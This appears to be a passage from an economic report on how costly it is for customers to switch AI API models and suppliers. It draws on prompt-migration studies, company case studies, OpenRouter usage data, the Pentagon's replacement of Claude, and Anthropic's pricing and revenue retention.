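How much performance a customer loses by reusing a prompt on a new model depends on whether the comparison is with the old model or with an adapted prompt on the new one. In *PromptBridge*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested prompts written for GPT-4o on other models, first unchanged and then adapted by an AI system. On one set of programming-contest problems, GPT-4o solved 5.5%, while the stronger o3 solved 48.6% with GPT-4o's prompt and 56.4% with an adapted one. A customer who kept the old prompt would have missed some of the possible improvement but still been far better off. On a set of easier problems, moving to the weaker Llama 3.1 70B with the old prompt reduced accuracy from 91.1% to 68.7%, and adapting the prompt recovered about half of the loss.

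Two other experiments compared prompts borrowed from another model with the new model's own starting prompt and found little difference on average. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tested prompts tuned for one model on others. Performance improved in 31 of 49 pairings, got worse in 16 and did not change in two. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested logical reasoning about short texts. Borrowed prompts lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average, and the models gave the same answer as before about 90% of the time.

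An average score can hide particular questions that stop working after a change of model, and a company's customers may notice them. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) gave 900 test items to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each, changing only the model's name. They counted an item as better or worse only if its pass rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change was unlikely to be due to chance. When they shuffled the models' labels as a check, the method found almost no false changes.

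From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score rose on all three tests, yet 5% to 8% of the items became reliably worse. From GPT-5.5 to Sol, the average on a test of following instructions fell by 3.9 points, and 13% of the items became worse. Nearly all of the 3.9-point fall disappeared when the marking ignored small differences in format, so Sol did the tasks about as well but broke exact output rules more often. That would make a program that expects a fixed format fail, though a person reading the answer might not care. The tests overstate the problem for simple applications, because Xu and Wu chose tests that these models neither always pass nor always fail.

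Tursio, which lets business users search databases in plain English, described moving its own product between models in *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025). The product sends about 33 requests to models for each question. Its prompts passed every test on GPT-4-32k, 98% of them on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. GPT-4.1 took instructions more literally. When asked about "the last three months", it did not sort the results by date, which GPT-4 had done without being told. Spelling out such rules in the prompts brought GPT-4.1 back to 100%.

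Verint's case is closer to the support assistant. Its question-answering system handles 5.3 million chats a month, mostly for call-centre staff, and ran on Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku until that model neared retirement. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tested eleven possible replacements. Verint ruled out two open-weight models from OpenAI because they couldn't keep to the required output format. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had the same trouble until the team added examples to the prompt. Its share of correct answers on Verint's own questions was then an estimated 9.8 percentage points higher than the old model's, at a lower price. Verint chose it as the main replacement, with an Amazon model for questions that involve files. The team also tried to improve the old prompt for the Amazon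 model, by hand and with software, but this didn't clearly help.

The evidence from Tursio and Verint is more encouraging than the laboratory results, probably because both companies had newer models to move to. Both also had tests in place and published their success, so their results may make migration look easier than it usually is. Fewer than 5% of the changes that Kim found mentioned a test suite.

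### What would the move cost?

The labour needed to move the support assistant can only be guessed, so the estimates below are itemised to let readers dispute each one. *AI Assurance* (2026) notes that a single question often passes through several prompts: one runs a safety check, one works out what the customer wants, one rewrites the question for searching, one writes the answer and one formats it. Each needs checking when the model changes. The estimates assume these five prompts, a handful of tools and an existing set of test questions. The last column is for a customer who stays with the same supplier but moves to its next model.

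| Task | Days to change supplier | Days to upgrade with the same supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Request format and settings | 3 | 1 |
| Tool definitions | 3 | 1 |
| Repairing five prompts | 15 | 10 |
| Re-embedding and checking the search | 4 | 0 |
| Running and marking tests | 10 | 10 |
| Security approval | 5 | 0 |
| Gradual launch and monitoring | 5 | 5 |
| **Total** | **45** | **27** |

At $800 a day, changing supplier costs $36,000, and the $100 for embeddings is negligible. Voss puts the cost of moving a cloud application at €24,000, so the two kinds of move cost similar amounts.

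Testing takes so long because software can't yet do all of the marking. Three people at Verint jointly marked 146 answers to find out how far they could trust automatic markers. The best marker still accepted more than a third of the wrong answers to Verint's own questions. Security approval takes only a few days of work but may take weeks of waiting. Verint tested only models that had passed an internal review for bias, privacy, licensing, cost and availability in every region it serves, which ruled out many candidates. A customer that buys the new model through a cloud provider it already uses may be able to skip part of the approval process.

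Venkataraman, Nikolakopoulos and colleagues at Amazon give a larger estimate in *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* (2026). They estimate that adapting prompts by hand takes about 60 person-days per model for a system that extracts product details from catalogue entries. The figure is the same for all five models they list, so it looks more like a rule of thumb than a measurement. The gain from this work was small. On Amazon's Nova Lite, a prompt reused word for word scored 75.1 on a combined measure of accuracy and completeness, and one that experts had rewritten scored 76.6. On the more capable Nova Premier, the rewritten prompt did no better.

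### When a supplier withdraws a model

An installed code library keeps working after its maker stops supporting it, but every request to a hosted AI model fails once the provider shuts it down. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for its generally available models, and Anthropic promises at least 60 days.

In Kim's data, an estimated 82% of customers' changes came after the shutdown, and the median for all the changes studied was 39 days after it. Longer notice seems to help. For Anthropic's models, which had 60 to 114 days' notice, 89% of changes were late, compared with about one in seven for the Assistants API, which had a full year. Of the late changes that the two checkers confirmed as genuine, they classed 40% as repairs and 45% as planned work with no sign of a fault. But some faults went unnoticed for weeks. One application for identifying dog breeds had answered "Golden Retriever"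 every time because its code hid the error.

Model retirements also reduce the extra cost of leaving a supplier. Suppose the support assistant answers a million questions a month, each with 3,000 tokens sent and 200 generated. At the invented prices of $3 per million tokens sent and $15 per million generated, the monthly bill is $12,000. Moving to a rival ordinarily costs $36,000. If the company expects to use the new model for a year, about how long Verint's models last, the rival has to be $3,000 a month cheaper, or 25%, to cover that cost. When the supplier withdraws the current model, staying requires a $21,600 upgrade. Moving to a rival then costs only $14,400 more than staying, so a saving of $1,200 a month, or 10%, is enough.

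Customers of cloud databases and business software rarely get such a moment. The online shop could leave its order system on DynamoDB for ten years, and its engineers would gradually forget how it works. A company that replaces its model every year has to keep its test questions current and its prompts somewhere its staff can find them, and it needs the same things to change supplier. Tursio lost GPT-4-32k with a year's notice and then GPT-4.5-preview with three months' notice. In response, it built 110 test questions from real use, graded by difficulty, to run against each new model. Verint has more than a dozen products that use language models, and plans to use its selection method on many of them.

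Smaller projects seem to benefit less from the practice. Kim found 85 that had been through at least two retirements. In these projects, 73% of changes were late the first time and the same share were late afterwards, though the later fixes came a median of 22 days after shutdown instead of 45. Most customers moved to the same supplier's next model, and only about 8% went to a different company. A team that learns of a retirement from an error message has little time to compare rivals, and the quickest fix is to switch to the successor the supplier recommends. Annual retirements therefore make leaving a supplier easy mainly for customers who prepare for them.

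### How much of the work can AI do?

AI tools already do much of the rewriting. In Kim's data, 43% of the changes listed an AI assistant as co-author. Venkataraman and colleagues report that automation cut the work of adapting prompts from 60 days to 2 days of supervision, with results about as good as the experts'. But on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the adapted prompts raised the cost of each request from 5.1 to 16.2 cents for a gain of about half a point in quality.

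If AI did nearly all of the work on formats, tools and prompts in the support assistant's move, that work might shrink from 21 days to about 4, and the whole move from 45 days to 28. Most of the remaining time would go to testing, approval and launch.

Developers' review time has also been a bottleneck in measured migrations of older software. *SDAD* (2026), a paper on building software with AI agents, reports that three developers at Google used a language model on 39 migrations over twelve months, making 595 changes with 93,574 edits. The model wrote about three-quarters of the changes, and participants estimated that the work took half as long as before. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) describes another Google project, in which AI moved 5,359 test files to a newer framework in three months. Developers accepted about 87% of the AI's code unaltered, and the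 time they spent reviewing it was the main thing that slowed the project.

Bloomberg, the financial data company, had a more severe version of this problem. In six months of operation, its migration system produced changes much faster than the teams responsible for the code could absorb them, according to *Hybrid LLM-Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (2026). The source code also didn't show which parts ran in production or which versions were installed where. The online shop would have the same difficulty leaving Amazon. An AI agent could rewrite every database query in a day, but someone would still have to discover that a shopper can pay and then see an empty order page.

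These projects all took place inside one company's own systems, where nobody had to move live customer data to a different supplier or pay for two systems at once. Published measurements of using AI to leave a cloud or software vendor are harder to find. *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (Alves, Politowski and Montandon, 2026) comes closer to the Post Office's problem. In that study, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, translated 12 features of a company's management software from Visual Basic 6, a discontinued language, into modern C#, with one attempt at each. The method suited some circumstances better than others, and 12 features would be a small part of a system such as Horizon.

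## How often do AI API customers actually switch?

AI API customers often change models but change suppliers much less often. Kim found that only about 8% of customers whose model was withdrawn went to a different company. Usage figures from the aggregator OpenRouter look similar. When Anthropic releases a model, most of the new model's early use comes from customers of Anthropic's previous one. But customers who have to leave a supplier can do so within months, as the US defence department did in 2026.

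### Turnover among the most used models

Demirer and colleagues collected the token counts that OpenRouter published for each model in 2025 and found that the leading model usually held first place for only a few months. The ten most used models of December 2025 handled about 60% of all tokens. The same ten had handled about 30% in September, and none of them had been released by February.

The leading company changed as well. Anthropic's share peaked at 50% in early 2025, and Google's rose to just above 40% by the middle of the year. From late August, xAI took a large share from both with Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap programming model. Demirer and colleagues still reported frequent turnover in the version they published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026.

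But market shares can change without anyone switching, because total use is growing fast. *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student paper from New York University, recorded 3.23 trillion tokens in a week of late August 2025 and 9.89 trillion in a week of late February 2026. A model with 40% of the first total would have had only 13% of the second if it had kept every customer and their use had stayed the same.

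Demirer and colleagues therefore looked at what happened to the models already in use in the 20 days before and after a major release.

| New model | What happened to the models already in use |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost almost as much use as the new model gained; rivals' models hardly changed |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost about as much as the new model gained, but kept many users |
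| Gemini 2.0 Flash (February 2025) | Little change; total use grew |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Growth in a DeepSeek model and Claude 3.7 Sonnet levelled off, with no sudden break |
| Grok Code Fast 1 (August 2025) | No change in the trend of the other leading models |

Anthropic's customers upgraded within days, while Google and xAI mostly gained usage that was new to OpenRouter. Few customers left one company for another in either case. Some of xAI's new usage came through Roo Code, a popular programming tool that offered the model for free.

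These comparisons cover only 20 days, so they would miss a company that spends two months testing a rival's model and then moves. The totals also combine everyone's use, so new customers could hide old ones leaving. Anthropic lost much of its 50% share during 2025, and some of that loss may have been customers moving away gradually.

How quickly customers switched also depended on the task. Programmers moved from Claude 3.5 to 3.7, then to 4 and 4.5, immediately after each release. For trivia and marketing, the most used model in late 2025 was one that Google had already replaced. If a cheap model already answers trivia questions well enough, customers have little reason to test a new one.

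### Using several models at once

Many firms now use more than one model, but few divide their work evenly. Demirer and colleagues also studied records of firms' use of Microsoft Azure's AI service from July 2023 to June 2025. The share of firms that used at least two models in a month rose from about 25% to nearly 50%. But in June 2025, most of these firms put more than 90% of their use on one model. Including the firms that used only one, at least three-quarters of all firms relied almost entirely on a single model.

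Using several models also doesn't mean using several suppliers. OpenAI's models were the only ones widely used on Azure in this period, so a firm that ran both GPT-4 and GPT-4o would count as using two models. When Microsoft's customers got access to GPT-4o in May 2024, the share of them using the two most popular older models dropped immediately, but nearly all of that switching was between OpenAI models. The Azure figures therefore can't be compared with the CMA's figure for customers who use more than one cloud.

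Demirer and colleagues think that most firms with a second model were only experimenting. That seems likely, because each model a company uses seriously needs its own adapted prompts and its own tests. Even so, sending a small share of requests to a second model could be useful if it comes from another supplier. In the estimate for the support assistant, request formats, tool definitions and security approval took up 11 of the 45 days needed to change supplier. A company that already sends 5% of its requests to a rival has done most of those 11 days' work, and its current supplier may know that.

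### Why OpenRouter's customers may switch more easily

OpenRouter's figures probably overstate how readily businesses in general change models. Its customers pay a fee to be able to switch models by changing a name, so they are likely to be the ones who most wanted easy switching. A bank that has bought a year of OpenAI's service through Azure wouldn't appear in the figures.

OpenRouter's users are mostly developers of mobile and web applications, and a disproportionate number work for young companies. A ten-person start-up is unlikely to need a committee's approval for each new supplier, as Verint did when it replaced Claude 3 Haiku. Programming accounts for nearly half of OpenRouter's recent use, and a programmer can often tell within minutes whether a new model's code works. Demirer and colleagues found that people using the same programming tool chose different models at the same time.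 A company whose assistant answers customers automatically has nobody who can judge a new model this way, so it has to run its test questions instead.

OpenRouter is also small next to the big clouds. It handled just over 100 trillion tokens in 2025, about as many as Azure's AI service handled in the second quarter alone.

Switching models is easy on OpenRouter, yet older models there often keep users after better ones arrive. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us*, a report on a workshop where Fradkin presented the findings, offers three possible explanations. Testing a new model may cost more than it appears to. Developers may have built their applications around the old one. Or the models may be good at different things, in which case the users who stay are content. Only the first two explanations involve switching costs, and total token counts can't distinguish them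 from the third.

### How readily do customers replace one model with another?

Where customers go when a price rises shows which products they consider close substitutes. Lisk measured this with cross-elasticity, the percentage by which use of one product rises when another's price rises by 1%. Lisk used the nested logit model, a standard method for estimating demand, which sorts products into groups and estimates how much more readily customers move within a group than between groups. The two groups were open-weight and proprietary (closed) models.

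The average cross-elasticity was 0.126 within a group and 0.008 between groups, a difference of about 15 times. So if one proprietary product's price rose by 10%, use of another proprietary product would rise by about 1.3%, and use of an open-weight product by less than 0.1%. Open-weight models cost far less for similar benchmark scores, but by this estimate few customers switch to them when proprietary prices rise.

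This result depends on how Lisk defined a product. The prices of individual models hardly ever changed in the 27 weeks studied, so Lisk combined each company's models into a flagship, a balanced and a cheap tier, which made 20 products in total. The tiers' average prices changed more, partly because customers moved between the models inside a tier. But a customer who moves from Google's flagship models to its cheap ones counts as moving within the proprietary group, just like one who moves from Google to Anthropic. The ratio is therefore evidence that the two groups are fairly separate, but not that customers readily change companies within either group.

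Lisk also had to assume how much AI use takes place outside OpenRouter. The ratio held steady when the assumed market was 1.5 or 2 times OpenRouter's volume, rose to about 52 at 2.5 times, and stopped making sense at 3 times.

In the same estimates, a 10% price increase reduced the average product's use by only about 7%, so the seller would have taken in slightly more money while serving fewer tokens. A seller that cared only about this year's profit would have raised its prices. Lisk suggests that AI companies may be holding prices down to attract developers who will later find it costly to leave, which is the first step in the lock-in sequence. But the 7% figure is less reliable than the ratio. If the market is assumed to be 1.5 times OpenRouter's volume, a 10% increase reduces use by about 10%, and the seller gains no revenue.

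Customers respond surprisingly little to price even when switching requires no rewriting. Demirer and colleagues compared companies that host the same open-weight model and found that a host that raised its price by 10% lost about 10% of its tokens. The memory-module shops on Pricewatch lost a larger share of their sales after a 1% rise. Some customers probably stay because their host is faster, since hosts' speeds can differ more than fivefold. The comparison also used day-to-day changes, and few customers check prices daily. So some customers stay with a host or a model because they haven't looked at the alternatives, not because leaving would be hard.

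### The Pentagon's move off Claude

Forced moves are better evidence of how hard it is to leave a provider than voluntary ones, because customers who expect trouble don't choose to move. In February 2026 the US defence department demanded that Anthropic accept "any lawful use" of its models. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on autonomous lethal weapons and on mass surveillance of Americans. Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, declared the company a supply-chain risk and gave it six months to hand its work over to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026). On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, or by early September, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

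Many of the people affected expected the move to take much longer. Claude had been the first AI model approved for classified networks, and users warned that replacing it could take 18 months, according to Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026). A source close to Palantir, the software company that hosted Claude for the military, said swapping the model itself was simple. Disconnecting Claude from each system separately and getting security approval for every replacement would take longer, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* People who had learned where Claude tended to go wrong would also have to learn the new model's mistakes. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, worried that they would keep checking for Claude's errors and miss the new model's.

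The department took a little over seven months to stop using Anthropic's tools. In mid-June, The Monexus' *The Pentagon's quiet AI shakeout* (2026) reported that two-thirds of daily AI workflows had already moved, though that figure rests on a brief wire item and may not be reliable. In September Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said that about 90% had moved and that the work on Palantir's Maven system, which analyses intelligence, had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The department had stopped using the tools by 5 October, according to a BBC story carried in Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). It missed its own deadline because Claude was built into several systems, according to 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a Korean account of the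 BBC's report.

Seven months is slow for changing a model's name in some code, but very fast for replacing a system in a large government department. The Post Office, by comparison, has been trying to leave Horizon for years. Claude was easier to remove partly because of how the military used it. Kahn described it as more like a chatbot than an agent, added on top of existing software to summarise large amounts of information. Maven was already connected to the data, so Palantir could swap in another model.

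The department still depended on Palantir. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said that the change had "no operational impact" and that users building applications now choose among models from xAI, OpenAI and Google and open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. He also said that this freedom to switch was driving Palantir's commercial growth (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Palantir benefits when models are easy to exchange because it sells the layer between the customer and the model.

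Both men had reason to describe the move as painless. Michael had led the department's side of the dispute, and Sankar's company had carried out much of the work. Michael also said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude. Earlier in the year, staff and contractors had told Reuters they were reluctant to give up Claude, which they considered better than the alternatives (Dawn's *Pentagon reaches agreements with top AI companies, but not Anthropic*). Both accounts could be accurate, because rivals released new models in between.

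One official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home could match four hours on government systems. The official attributed the difference more to the department's general AI platform, which had no API access or connection to email, than to the choice of model.

The seven months measure time, not cost. The department was under orders to leave, so it could not stop if the work proved too expensive. A company considering a move to save 20% can stop, and often will. The Pentagon's experience is therefore some evidence that large customers can leave, but we can learn little from it about how much extra they would pay before trying.

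The order also affected contractors. Ten start-ups backed by the investment firm J2 Ventures stopped using Claude for defence work and began to replace it within about a week, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. They are small companies chosen by one investor, and they only had to replace Claude in their defence work. But unlike the department, they had no say in the dispute or its timing, so they are a fairer test of whether an unprepared customer can change supplier.

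Michael said that relying on a single model would have been a mistake even without the dispute, because the model might have fallen behind its rivals. The department now uses several suppliers, unlike most of the Azure firms in Demirer and colleagues' records.

### Nineteen days without two models

A second forced change affected more of Anthropic's customers. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

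The interruption was probably too short to make many customers leave for good. Kim found that after ordinary retirements, the median fix came 39 days after shutdown. At that pace, most of the affected applications would not yet have been fixed when the models came back. Customers who acted sooner could more easily go back to an older Claude model than move to a rival, and they might still have had the prompts and test results for it.

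Even a short interruption may have changed how customers prepare. A company that has lost its main model once has more reason to keep a second supplier approved and tested, which would lower its switching cost even if it sent all its requests back to Anthropic in July. The clearest sign of this would be a lasting rise in the share of Anthropic's customers who also use a rival.

### What Anthropic's revenue retention measures

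According to the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026, before selling shares to the public, customers can end their contracts at short notice and the company's revenue retention is near 900%. Revenue retention usually means what a group of customers pays now, divided by what the same group paid a year ago. A figure that high could suggest that customers can't leave, which seems to conflict with the contract terms.

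Net revenue retention mostly measures growth. Suppose ten customers each paid Anthropic $100,000 last year, or $1 million in total. Four have since left for rivals, and the other six now pay $1.5 million each, or $9 million in total. Retention is 900%, even though 40% of the customers have left. Because the measure counts money rather than customers, a few very large buyers can also determine most of the result.

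Lock-in raises bills by letting the seller charge more for the same use. When Broadcom raised Rijkswaterstaat's bill for VMware by 85%, revenue retention from that one customer would have been about 185%, even if the agency used no more of the software. To reach 900% through price increases alone, Anthropic would have had to charge its customers nine times as much for the same work. Makers of closed models mostly keep each model at its launch price, so nearly all of Anthropic's increase must have come from customers using more tokens or choosing more expensive models.

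Customers can also increase their spending with two suppliers at once. A company that went from $100,000 to $900,000 a year with Anthropic may also have gone from nothing to $2 million with OpenAI, and Anthropic's retention would be the same either way. Anthropic's share of each customer's total spending on models and the number of customers who left would be more informative about switching.

The short notice periods do matter, because a customer that can end its contract within weeks isn't tied by a three-year term like Broadcom's or by a committed-spend agreement. Its switching cost is mainly the engineering and testing. For the support assistant, that was about $36,000, or three months of its $12,000 monthly bill. If its use grew ninefold, the bill would rise to $108,000 a month, but rewriting five prompts and running the tests would still cost about the same, which is only ten days of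 spending at the new rate. A growing customer is therefore easier for a competitor to win, unless it is also adding new applications that must each be moved separately.

Retention will be better evidence of lock-in once customers' use stops growing so quickly. If retention settled at 110% while customers sent about the same number of tokens to the same kinds of models, higher prices would be the most likely reason.

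## Do AI API prices look like prices in a locked-in market?

AI API prices mostly don't look like prices in a locked-in market. OpenAI and Anthropic both lowered prices in the second half of 2026, and some large customers moved work to cheaper models. However, customers pay several times more for closed models than for open-weight models with similar test scores, and Anthropic takes in almost seven dollars for every dollar it spends on serving tokens. These two facts are more consistent with lock-in, but better models and scarce computing power probably explain more of them than switching costs do.

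### Three different prices

The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. That is a 750-fold fall, compared with about 47-fold over 18 months at the average rate.

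The price of the best model doesn't fall this way, because sellers keep replacing the best model with a better one. The table shows what one request costs if the customer sends 10,000 tokens, gets 1,000 back and has nothing stored from earlier requests. The GPT-5 price comes from *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025), and the Claude prices from *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra.

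| Model | Date | Per million tokens sent | Per million generated | One request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | November 2025 | $1.25 | $10 | 2.25 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | November 2026 | $2 | $10 | 3 cents |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | $4 | $20 | 6 cents |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | November 2026 | $10 | $50 | 15 cents |

GPT-5 and the Claude models come from rival companies, so the table doesn't show any one seller raising its prices. But a customer who always wants a top model may well pay as much per token as a year ago, while one content with a model as capable as last year's best can pay a small fraction of last year's price.

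The average price customers paid per token stayed roughly constant in 2025, according to Demirer and colleagues, even though the price of matching the best 2023 models had fallen by a factor of about 1,000. This could happen with or without lock-in. Suppose every customer uses a model that costs $10 per million tokens, and a year later an equally good model costs $1 and a much better one costs $10. If everyone moves to the better one, the average is still $10, and nobody is worse off. If everyone were stuck on the old model at its old price, the average would also be $10. The leading models of 2025 usually lost first place within months, so upgrading is a better explanation than lock-in for that year.

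### Who got the price cuts?

OpenAI halved the price of new models for customers who reach them through intermediaries such as OpenRouter and Vercel, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post that summarises reporting by the technology news site The Information. In late September, OpenAI launched another set of models, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, advertised as "half the price per token, and even less per task". The company was trying to catch up with Anthropic, which had overtaken it in revenue earlier in the year.

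The theory of switching costs predicts that a seller who can tell its buyers apart will charge less to those who can switch easily, which fits the discount for intermediaries' customers. OpenRouter's customers can change models by changing a name, so a low price wins more of them than it would among companies that connect to OpenAI directly. But a direct customer can also open an OpenRouter account. It would have to change its connection and perhaps get a new supplier approved, and it would then pay about 53% of the full price, including the 5.5% fee on credits. If that is all direct customers have to do to avoid the higher price, a seller can't overcharge them by much for long.

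Anthropic's cuts came mostly with new models. In an amended prospectus, the company estimated that lower prices on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Revenue still rose from $11.6 billion to $17.0 billion. Without the reductions it would have been about $17.6 billion, so customers paid roughly 3.4% less than they would have at the earlier prices. At that rate every quarter, prices would fall by about 13% a year. This is much smaller than the fall Epoch AI estimates, because Anthropic's customers mostly buy newer models rather than last year's level of ability at this year's price.

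### Why pay six times as much for a closed model?

Demirer and colleagues found that in 2025 open-weight models were about 90% cheaper than closed models of the same measured intelligence, but handled less than 30% of the tokens on OpenRouter. If only price and test scores mattered, customers would have switched to the open-weight models. Lock-in is one possible reason they didn't.

Nagle and Yue tried to measure how much money customers were giving up by using closed models. On average, closed models handled 80% of OpenRouter's tokens and cost six times as much as open ones, so they took at least 95% of the spending. Closed models scored about 10% higher on the main tests, but the best open-weight models caught up within three to six months.

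They then looked for cases in which a customer used a closed model when an open-weight one scored higher and cost less, and calculated what each customer would have saved by switching. On OpenRouter, the savings for 2025 would have totaled $104 million to $146 million, or 57% to 80% of everything spent there. They applied these shares to three estimates of the whole market's size, from $35.1 billion to $60.4 billion, and got potential savings of $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion. Their preferred figure is $24.8 billion. Using a similar method, they estimated that customers who already used open-weight models saved only $0.35 billion to $1.23 billion.

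The $24.8 billion is a rough guess, because each dollar spent on OpenRouter stands for about $190 spent elsewhere, mostly by companies that buy directly. Nagle and Yue treat the figure as the value customers put on everything that prices and test scores leave out, including switching costs, trust in a brand and reluctance to use foreign models. Their data can't separate these, and the figure isn't a measure of overcharging.

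In the earlier estimate for the support assistant, the engineering work to change supplier cost $36,000 and the monthly bill was $12,000. A 70% saving, or $8,400 a month, would repay that cost in a little over four months. With the same percentage saving, the same move would pay for itself within a year for any application that costs more than about $4,300 a month to run. Many small applications fall below that line, so for them switching costs could easily explain the puzzle. But customers who spend at least $100,000 a year, or about $8,300 a month, bring in 74% of Anthropic's revenue, according to Sacra. The cost of one move can't explain why they pay so much more, unless they divide their spending among many small applications that each need a separate move.

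Growth also counts against switching costs as the main reason. In Lisk's figures, OpenRouter's volume tripled in six months, so about two-thirds of the later tokens came from new use. An application that someone is building for the first time has no old prompts to rewrite, yet closed models still handled most of the tokens. (Some of the growth came from existing applications with more users, where the old prompts did matter.)

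#### Quality that tests miss

Customers seem to choose models carefully by task, which suggests that quality matters to them. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers mostly use models close to the best available, while people who want translation or role-play use much weaker ones. In programming, a small difference in quality can be worth far more than the difference in price. Suppose a task costs $1 with an open-weight model and $6 with a closed one, and the developer who checks the result costs $100 an hour. The closed model is worth the extra $5 if it saves the developer three minutes of corrections.

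Test scores can miss quality differences, such as the formatting errors that led Verint to reject two open-weight models. But Verint chose a third open-weight model as its main replacement, so quality can't justify the whole premium for everyone.

#### Trust and habit

Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. Chinese open-weight models averaged 13% of OpenRouter's weekly tokens in the year to November 2025, about the same as open-weight models from elsewhere, according to *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study of 100 trillion tokens by staff at OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Companies that won't send their data to China can now use these models through American hosts. Hosts such as Fireworks sell Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on computers in the United States and keep none of the customer's data. A company that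 still refuses to use it must be worried about the model itself or about what its own customers would think.

Habit probably mattered as well, because many customers moved once their bills became large enough to worry about. By June 2026, Chinese models were handling more of OpenRouter's tokens than American ones, a reversal since the start of the year, according to PYMNTS's *Soaring AI Costs Push Enterprise Buyers to Cheaper Chinese Models* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. Executives said they had capped their staff's use, told them to try older and cheaper models, and adopted open-weight ones. Costs had risen because agents use more computing power than chatbots and because AI companies had moved from flat subscriptions to charging by the token. Moving an application was probably no easier in June than in January, but the reward for doing it had grown. (The Chinese models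 had also improved, so habit isn't the only explanation.)

This change weakens the puzzle as it stood in 2025, and there were already signs of it late that year. Aubakirova and colleagues found that open-weight models had reached about a third of use and kept their gains after the first weeks of each release. Demirer and colleagues, who collected OpenRouter's public figures, thought the share had been falling since August. Closed models still receive far more of the spending. If open-weight models handled half of all tokens at a sixth of the price, closed models would still take 86% of the spending. Large companies that buy directly may also have shifted less toward open-weight models than OpenRouter's customers.

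### Discounts that run out

Contracts with large customers show the closest thing to harvesting. Companies that commit to spending millions of dollars a year with Anthropic or OpenAI get a discount, which managers at three software firms told The Information was around 15% at Anthropic. According to Parekh, sellers differ in what they do once a customer has spent the committed amount.

| Seller | Price after the customer reaches its committed amount |
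|---|---|
| Anthropic | The discount ends; the customer signs a new agreement or pays more |
| OpenAI | The discount lasts for the rest of the month and one more month |
| Amazon, Microsoft and Google's clouds | The discount usually lasts for the rest of the agreement |

One buyer said that Anthropic's sales staff call and email "the second you hit the cap". Losing a 15% discount raises the price by about 18%, since what cost 85 cents now costs a dollar. If a company commits to spending $10 million at that discount but needs twice as many tokens as that buys, paying full price for the second half would bring its total to about $21.8 million, instead of $20 million.

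This looks like a seller taking advantage of customers who can't stop halfway through a project. But Anthropic's cap also makes work beyond it easier to lose, because a rival has to beat only the full price, not the discounted one. Cloud discounts that grow with spending have the opposite effect, because they make it costly to move part of the work to a rival.

The next contract locks the customer in. To get the discount back, the customer has to promise to spend more, and it then owes the money whether or not it uses the tokens. A rival would practically have to give its model away to win the work that the promised amount covers. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic has been moving business customers towards multi-year contracts of this kind, which they can't cancel.

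So far these contracts cover little of Anthropic's business. According to Sacra, customers had committed to $13.8 billion of future revenue at the end of September 2026, less than the company's revenue in the previous three months. Committed revenue had grown by 28% since June and quarterly revenue by 47%, so the company was becoming less reliant on commitments. Buyers are also wary of committing. *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, from the technology advisory firm Forrester, recommends that they resist long-term contracts to limit lock-in. Palazzolo's *It's Contract Renewal Season, But Some Customers Aren't Biting* reports that large customers were renegotiating their annual contracts in November, and that not all of them wanted to commit to more.

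In April, Anthropic raised costs for heavy users of its flat-rate Claude subscriptions by no longer letting them run other companies' agents on those plans. A user on the $200 monthly plan whose agent used $1,000 of tokens a month at API prices would have to pay five times as much to keep running it the same way. Anthropic also changed how it charges businesses for Claude Code and Cowork, its own agents for programming and office work, which made them more expensive.

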